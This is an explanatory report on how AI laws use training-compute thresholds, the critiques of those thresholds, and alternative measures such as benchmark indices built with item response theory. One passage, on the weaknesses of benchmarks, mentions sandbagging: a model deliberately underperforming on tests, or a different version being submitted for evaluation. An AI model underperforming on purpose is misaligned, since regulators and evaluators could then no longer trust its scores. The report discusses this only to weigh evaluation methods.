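# Measuring AI capability without counting computing operations, and what NIST could recommend

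## Why laws count computing operations, and why people want another measure

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which models their rules cover. These are general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Legislators mostly want to cover frontier models, the few that are among the most capable of their time, without burdening everyone else, but they have no agreed way to measure what a model can do. In Europe and the United States, they instead set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations, and the law covers a model if its training took more than that.

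The number of computing operations used to train a model is easy to measure, so laws use it as a proxy. Legislators care about capability, meaning what a model can do given suitable instructions, tools and time, and about the harm that could follow, but these are hard to measure. For years, models trained with more operations were generally better. That relation has weakened since 2024 because developers have found ways to improve models that add little to the count or are not included in it, so people want another measure.

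### What the count includes

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numeric values that make it up, until it predicts its training data well. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and each such calculation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. As a rule of thumb, training a language model of the usual design takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

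The total number of operations is easily confused with speed because the abbreviations are similar. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip can work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed. A legal rule about computing capacity applies to whoever owns the hardware, regardless of what runs on it, whereas a rule about training compute applies to the model.

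There is less agreement about which operations to count. Developers first put a model through pre-training, one long run on a very large body of data, and then through post-training, further stages that teach it to follow instructions, to reason or to refuse certain requests. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known regularities between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller and more specific set of data, usually adds only around 1% to the total. Counting fine-tuning would also mean measuring again each time another firm adapts the model. The EU's AI Act does include fine-tuning, along with the generation of synthetic training data. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate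 covered model.

### The lines that governments have drawn

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as reprinted by Prighter, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it is above a threshold of 10^25 operations. Regulators may also judge these capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. The drafters called the count "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in a recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, an edition of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The rationale for the number itself is thin. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it was meant to capture the most advanced models. Providers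 of models above the threshold have to notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

American rules use a threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order also had a rule about the capacity of computing clusters and, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes, a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models that use biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold stayed in use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025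 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on it, and the California law adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that in April 2025 about 30 public models were above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and two were above the American threshold of 10^26. Extrapolating from the growth of computing capacity, they expected 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one. These counts are worldwide, and some of the models will never be on sale in the EU or will fall outside the law for another reason. For a threshold that instead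 covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast was only 14 to 16 models a year.

European officials have known about this for some time. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, though, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Experts and EU governments had asked for one, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

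### From operations to risk

Laws use compute thresholds because more compute lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, and a model with lower loss can usually do more. A more capable model is more dangerous if misused. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures will do more harm.

Heim and Koessler lay out this chain and acknowledge its weaknesses. The link from compute to loss is the firmest, and researchers have fitted smooth curves to it, known as scaling laws. Capability improves less evenly as loss falls. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They may be right, but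 this helps a regulator little, since the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a car crashes. The last step, from capability to risk, depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

They still defend it, mostly for administrative reasons. The count is a single number that a developer can easily work out from the model's design or from hardware records, and it does not go out of date as a benchmark does. Leading companies plan their training runs carefully because the runs tie up tens of thousands of chips, so they can estimate the total before training begins. That lets them have protection against theft in place during training. The EU's notification rule also depends on this early estimate. A recital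 in Hannes Snellman's edition gives providers two weeks to notify after they meet the threshold or learn that they will meet it. Capability tests cannot give that much warning because there is no model to test before training.

Outsiders can check the count as well. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much a customer has used them without seeing the model's architecture or data. The count is also hard to game, because training with fewer operations and the same methods produces a worse model. Under a benchmark limit, a developer might lower the model's score while keeping the ability. Cost also rises with the count, so laws that use it spare small firms and universities. Assuming a rather optimistic rental price, Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

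They would use the number only as an initial filter, to help regulators decide where to look and to require companies to examine their own models. Tests of capability and assessments of risk should then decide which safety measures a model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although nobody thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number. In general, they argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on it should be.

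This answers much of the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, since later tests can show that they are harmless. It helps less with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody has to run the later tests on them, however precise those tests are.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the most sustained attack on the idea. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and observed that no government had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and to leak more of the private data they have memorised, but those effects appear in models far below either threshold. At the time, no deployed model met the American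 threshold and only a handful met the European one, so governments were betting that some new danger would appear at a scale nobody had yet reached. Predictions of which abilities appear at which scale had a poor record.

Her evidence that size is a bad guide comes largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over two years, more and more large models on it scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, and Aya 23, with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

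The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the leaderboard sorts models by parameters and the laws count operations. A small model trained on enough text can use more operations than a large one. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 7 × 10^23 operations, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 0.4 trillion tokens uses about 4 × 10^23. Common estimates also put the models she names below 10^25 operations, so her examples do not show a model under a legal threshold outperforming one above it.

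Hooker's criticism of how the rules were drafted has held up better. The laws of 2023 and 2024 did not specify how to count operations in many situations, and a developer who wants to stay under a threshold can exploit that. She cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. She also wanted governments to state which future risks they had in mind, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the threshold works.

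Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker misreads the purpose of thresholds, though both sides regard compute as a crude proxy and want other measures used alongside it. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset each year to a set percentile of new models, and would combine compute with several other measures in an index. Heim and Koessler would keep using compute to decide which models first come to a regulator's attention. The two sides mainly disagree about whether compute still identifies the right models for that first look.

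### What has weakened the link

Around September 2024, about two months after Hooker published, developers began to release reasoning models, whose post-training rewards them for working through a problem at length and getting it right. A joint essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, describes the effect. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48%, and its reasoning model o1, at a high setting, scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same number of operations used for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The amount of additional training is a guess, as is the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part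 of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers.

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero is a more direct example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during a stage of reasoning training that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. Some operations evidently add more capability than others, but a law that counts only their total treats them as equal. The compute used for reasoning training has also been growing about tenfold every three to five months, which greatly weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that post-training is too small to count.

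GPT-5 is the best-known result of the shift. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at coding, search and much else. Until then, each whole-numbered generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Epoch attributes the change to new techniques that let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training matches the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and more time than competitive pressure allowed.

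OpenAI has not published the numbers, and Epoch presents the tenfold saving as a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, the total for GPT-5 was probably higher. Epoch did not expect the reversal to last, and in September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Still, this case shows that a better model can have a lower operation count than its predecessor. Epoch also found more widely that the models with the highest counts were often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

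Some of the computation that makes a model capable is done by other models and left out of the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the internal outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Regulators usually count only the student's operations, though most of what the student learns comes from the teacher's training. Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU rules count the compute used to generate this text, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Neither includes reward models, which score a model's attempts during post-training and so shape what it learns.

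A model's capability can keep growing after release while its count of training operations stays the same. A model that is allowed to spend more computation on each question, search the web or run its own code can do things that the model alone cannot. Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to programming tools and databases, is a far better programmer than the model alone, without any further training. A developer could release an upgrade of this kind every month without adding to the total that decides the model's legal status.

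The joint essay does not recommend dropping the measure. It predicts that the most advanced capabilities will continue to appear where spending on compute is highest, and it cites as an advantage that companies fix the number before training and auditors can check it afterwards. But it raises the concern that the operations regulators count make up a shrinking share of what produces capability.

### A fixed line and better algorithms

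Algorithms also improve, so the same capability takes fewer operations each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for both language models and image recognition have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

As efficiency improves, the number of operations needed for a given capability can fall below a legal threshold. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability will take 10^26 divided by 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 10^26 divided by 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is well below even the European threshold.

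| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. Researchers infer the rate by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well, and for many recent models they also have to estimate the training compute. The result depends on which test they use to compare performance and on what they count as an algorithm. The nine-month figure also predates reasoning models. Epoch estimates that reasoning saves nine tenths of pre-training compute, which equals about two and a half years of progress at the older rate. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can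 have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times the original compute. These gains come in jumps, which a yearly average hides. The table is best read as a range of possibilities for someone who has to set a fixed number in a statute.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too low to identify the frontier, since ordinary models pass it as training runs grow. It can also be too high to guard against a particular dangerous ability, since models will eventually have that ability with fewer operations than the threshold. Raising the threshold helps identify the frontier but lets more models with the dangerous ability fall below it. Lowering it does the reverse and also brings in ever smaller firms, because the computing that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years. If better pre-training algorithms were the only problem, a regulator could revise the threshold on a schedule. According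 to the joint essay, this probably won't be enough, because nobody yet understands how the newer uses of compute combine to produce capability.

### NIST

One body that could recommend a different measure is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST develops standards and measurement methods and publishes technical guidance, which companies are free to ignore because NIST is not a regulator. Its unit for testing advanced AI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST told its staff and partners that the unit would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence"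 (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The unit has worked with developers by voluntary agreement throughout, and its present tasks include testing models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons.

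## Deciding what the measure has to do

Whether another measure is better than training compute depends on what it is used for. Governments and researchers want a measure for at least five purposes: deciding before training which developers must report, deciding before release which models to test, triggering safeguards, tracking progress, and comparing countries. A measure that works well for one purpose can fail for another, mostly because of timing. A developer can work out training compute from its plans, but it can't get a test score until it has a model to test.

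### Five jobs

The EU's two-week notification rule is an example of reporting before training. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one to three weeks before its final pre-training run begins, a developer can be sure it will cross the threshold. At that stage a regulator can learn how many chips of what type the developer will use, and for how long, but nothing about what the model will be able to do. They concede that such an early notice has limited value for assessing risk, and recommend further reports when training ends and when the model is final. Tests can't replace the early notice, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's abilities before training unreliable because the forecasters disagree so much.

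After training, regulators could use test results to decide which models to examine before release. They can't examine all of them closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier models employ only a few hundred people full time to do so. The measure therefore has to produce a short list with little staff time. Training compute can do that, and so could a quick set of benchmarks, provided developers can't easily lower their own scores.

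Safeguards need a measure more closely tied to the danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already written frameworks around particular abilities, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. An operation count is a very weak indicator of any of these. Testing for the ability directly is much better, but it comes too late for one important safeguard, security against theft, because a thief could steal the model during training.

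Someone who tracks progress can wait for the finished model but needs scores that remain comparable for years. Compute is a poor measure for this, since a chart of operations would probably show a step backwards from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Developers benefit from a low score when they want to avoid regulation and from a high score when they want customers, so a test that serves both purposes needs protection against cheating in both directions.

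To compare countries, researchers have to measure models whose developers may have no reason to help them. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models in 2025 to have described its training methods and use of compute in detail. A comparison by compute would therefore rest largely on guesses about the other developers. Anyone can run the same test on every publicly available model, though this leaves out models that companies have not released. Brundage and colleagues know of no case in which outsiders tested a Chinese model before its release.

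### Seven requirements

Heim and Koessler see six advantages in training compute. Five of them serve as requirements for any measure, which should be available early, cheap to obtain, open to outside checks, hard to game and related to risk. The sixth is that using compute spares small firms, which a law can also do with a separate spending or revenue test. Durability and legal certainty, which Heim and Koessler treat as benefits of easy measurement, should be separate requirements because compute does less well on them.

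| Requirement | What it means | How training compute does |
|---|---|---|
| Available early | The developer knows the result before training, or at least before release | Well. The developer can estimate it from the training plan |
| Cheap | Measuring takes little money or expert time | Well. It takes simple arithmetic on design or hardware records |
| Checkable by an outsider | Someone other than the developer can confirm the result | Partly. Outsiders can cross-check a declared figure but struggle to find undeclared runs |
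| Hard to game | The developer can't change the result without changing the model's real ability | Partly. Using fewer operations weakens a model, unless the developer shifts work to operations that don't count |
| Related to risk | A higher result means a more dangerous model | Badly, and worse since reasoning models arrived |
| Stable over the years | The same result means the same thing later | Partly. The unit never changes, but the same number of operations buys more capability each year |
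| Clear | A developer can tell whether the law covers its model | Well for an ordinary training run, badly near the line and for some newer methods |

Outside checks matter because a company may otherwise decide for itself that a law does not apply to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to the companies. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which nobody can tell whether a silent company is breaking the rule or is not covered by it.

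Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates of training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. The other uses the number of model parameters and training tokens. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the same model might be estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations by one method and 1.6 × 10^25 by the other, on opposite sides of the European threshold. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong, although a developer could falsify both figures.

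Cloud companies hold independent records, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer may own its data centre or split a run among several providers. Undeclared runs are even harder to find. Regulators would need to know who rents or owns large clusters of chips, or rely on whistleblowers. They could also use capability tests to check the compute count, by investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

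A compute count is least clear when other models write the training text. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers and keep only the best, so one training example can take ten or a hundred times as much computation as a single answer. UltraFeedback, a public data set, used 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues suggest treating this work as data preparation rather than training, although a recital of the AI Act counts it toward training compute.

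Lennart Heim co-wrote both studies, and his advice on what to count changed between them. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. The 2025 study recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions. It warns that any such definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that fall outside it.

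Another measure can easily track risk more closely than compute does, but it will have much more trouble matching compute on timing and cost. Even if it falls short on those, it may still be the better choice for tasks that begin after training.

### How the EU AI Act combines several measures

The AI Act uses training compute, though not alone, to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays covered.

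The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, and *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of them rather than a formula.

The first possible measure is the number of parameters. Developers know it before training, but it is a poor guide to ability, as Hooker's comparisons of large and small models showed. It is an even poorer guide for sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A sparse model may have far more parameters than an ordinary model and still do no more computation per word.

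Annex XIII also lists the quantity and quality of the training data. A developer can count the tokens, but outsiders usually can't see the data, and quality has no agreed unit.

Training compute is again a criterion, so a count somewhat below 10^25 operations can still weigh in favour of designation. The Commission may also consider the estimated cost of training, the time it took or the energy it used, which helps when it lacks the operation count or doesn't trust it.

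A model's modalities are the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images, audio or video. Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different modalities currently need vastly different amounts of compute. A threshold that suits text models may therefore be far too high for models of another modality.

Of the Act's criteria, benchmark results and other evaluations come closest to its real target. They require a finished model, and the Act sets no passing score. However, *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so Europe could adopt a capability score without rewriting the law.

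The last two criteria concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. Some harms depend on wide use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a model's biases, which become a systemic risk when very many people rely on the model. But users can only be counted after release, and a developer whose model anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

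A developer could use 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold, to train a model that scores as well as the best on the market, partly by having it imitate a larger model. If 15,000 European businesses signed up, the Commission could designate the model based on its benchmark results and number of business users, but by then thousands of them would already depend on it.

The developer in this example might also have broken the law without knowing it, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. There is no official benchmark score for these capabilities, so a provider below the compute threshold cannot be sure whether its model qualifies. Once its model is designated, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and it must give new reasons.

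Erben and colleagues answer Hooker by arguing that the Commission doesn't have to lower the threshold to catch small but capable models, because it can designate them one at a time. This works only if the Commission finds those models. Designation is more closely related to risk than a compute count is, but it comes later and is much harder for a developer to predict.

### What the Joint Research Centre's experts concluded about alternatives

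Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute is still the best available proxy for capability before release. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would also raise the European threshold to 10^26 operations, because the present one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. These are their views, not the Commission's. Heim had already argued for compute thresholds, so the study is not independent support for his earlier paper.

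They consider training cost a feasible alternative to compute, but one with little advantage over it. A threshold in dollars measures much the same thing, and the amount of computing it represents changes with prices. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.35 each year, a budget that pays for 10^25 operations today will pay for about 2.5 × 10^25 after three years. It is also unclear whether training cost includes salaries and failed experiments.

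Benchmark scores measure capability directly, but the study's objections to them are more serious. Scores change with the wording of a question and the way the evaluator lets the model reason. Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator may not have brought it out. A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it releases. Policymakers may also mistake a good set of scores for a complete picture of the risk.

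These objections apply most strongly to a single benchmark, and the same paper suggests using a varied "basket" of benchmarks with standard instructions. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to extract one measure of capability from many benchmarks and use it to identify models with high-impact capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a double trigger that adds safety benchmarks to capability scores. Neither approach provides a score before a model is trained.

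Heim and Koessler discuss two further candidates. One is effective compute, which corrects the operation count for better algorithms. If a new model performs as well as an older method would have with four times the operations, the new model has four times the effective compute. This would account for the falling number of operations that a given capability requires, but someone has to choose how to measure performance. If they choose loss, effective compute is little better than ordinary compute as an indicator of risk. If they choose a benchmark, effective compute has the benchmark's weaknesses, including the need for a finished model.

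The other candidate is a direct estimate of risk, meaning how likely various harms are and how bad they would be. This is what a regulator wants to know in principle, but there is little past data and things could go wrong in a great many ways, so the estimate depends on expert judgement. Heim and Koessler would let such estimates inform decisions about safeguards but not yet determine them.

### Sorting thresholds by what they measure

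Governor Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four groups and give a precedent from another field for each.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere in law |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with up to 10 employees from record-keeping |
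| The cost of the model | Training compute | US air pollution permits depend on tons emitted per year |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limits on lead in children's products depend on laboratory tests |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Their main advice is to choose the kind of measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can use firm size, while one meant to prevent misuse should use test results for the relevant abilities. For laws about large-scale disruption, they would look at how widely people use the model.

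They advise against general measures of the developer, such as company size, at least for AI. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had fairly few employees. A threshold based on company size could miss such firms and catch a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. They would use training compute at most as an easy first filter, not as the only measure. They consider tests of risk and measures of impact promising, but there is no agreement yet on which tests are trustworthy enough, and developers of freely downloadable models may not know who uses them.

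This sorting helps match a measure to a law's purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. A law against misuse may well need to base safeguards on test results but still use compute to require protection against theft during training.

### Defining the frontier by comparison

A law could also cover whichever models are close to the best at the time, instead of setting a fixed level. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly includes models that outperform every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. Its definition covers only models, while Brundage and colleagues also include complete systems, which combine a model with the software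 and tools around it.

A relative definition is based on what models can do, and it doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. Suppose the best model a year ago scored 60 on some set of tests and the best today scores 80. Any model that scores at least 60 is then within a year of the frontier. Next year the threshold rises to 80 without an amendment to the law.

However, the number of models covered depends on the pace of progress. If the best score had risen only from 60 to 62, few models would have beaten last year's best, so the law would cover few. Rapid progress could bring in a great many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a specialised model may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover such models.

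If a legal duty covered only models less than a year behind the best, a model could drop out of coverage because competitors had released better ones, even though it was as dangerous as before. Its developer also couldn't be sure before training whether the model would be covered, since that would depend partly on other companies. Brundage and colleagues offer their definition for auditing and policy discussion, and they recognise that cruder proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Anyone writing the definition into law would first have to specify the tests and how to combine their results, because a model may be ahead of last year's best in programming but behind it in science.

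## Combining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which means the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

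A test that is too hard also fails to rank models, because they all score near zero. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but much less sensitive to differences elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of ability, but few questions fall at any one level, so the results are noisy.

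Tracking models over several years therefore requires combining tests. A plain average doesn't work because models are run on different tests. A model from 2023 might average 80% on easy tests and one from 2026 might average 40% on hard ones, which would put the older model ahead. The calculation has to account for each test's difficulty, which isn't known in advance for a new test.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

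Psychologists and examiners had the same problem with people, and solved it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together, on one scale. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the method is meant to use people's answers to place them on a scale of something that can't be observed directly, such as knowledge or stress.

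Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI models. Epoch AI uses their approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one score computed from its results on many benchmarks. The formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In ordinary item response theory, this value is the probability that a test taker solves one task. Ho and colleagues instead treat it as the share of a whole benchmark that a model gets right, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

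If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The table shows the formula's scores for two models, one unit of capability apart, on three benchmarks with a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark (D = −3) | Medium benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Model with C = 1 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| Difference | 3 points | 23 points | 7 points |

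The two models are equally far apart in every column, but the gap is obvious only on the medium benchmark. The formula recovers this constant gap by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The better model's odds are about 2.7 times the other model's on each of the three benchmarks.

A steeper slope spreads the same models' scores further apart. With a slope of 2, the better model would score 88% on the medium benchmark instead of 73%, and with a slope of 0.5 it would score 62%. Benchmarks have steep slopes when their tasks are about equally hard. Models go from failing most of the tasks to solving most of them within a short stretch of progress, so these benchmarks saturate quickly.

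Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a computer then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. Their data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so the resulting measure of capability doesn't depend on the operation count.

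### How shared models link an old test to a new one

The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models connect them. Suppose an old model took only an old test, a new model took only a new test, and each scored 50%. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. The old model's capability is therefore 0, but the new model's could be anything because the new test's difficulty is unknown.

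Suppose a third model took both tests, scoring 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. The formula gives 88% when capability is 2 above difficulty, so the third model's capability is 2. The formula gives 27% when capability is 1 below difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. The new model scored 50% on that test, so its capability is also 3, which is three units above the old model's.

One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes the slope. In practice, researchers have to estimate both the slope and the difficulty of a new test, which takes at least two shared models of different ability, and more if the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and Epoch AI has the same requirement. Epoch AI says the current index joins 41 benchmarks this way.

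The links between tests are weakest for the newest and hardest ones, where few models have scored well. When most scores are close to zero, a test of difficulty 5 looks much like one of difficulty 7. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, and they report much more uncertainty about these estimates. This is a problem for a regulator, who mostly cares about the strongest models.

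### A scale with no natural zero or unit

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. Somebody has to choose both, much as Anders Celsius chose two fixed points for his thermometer.

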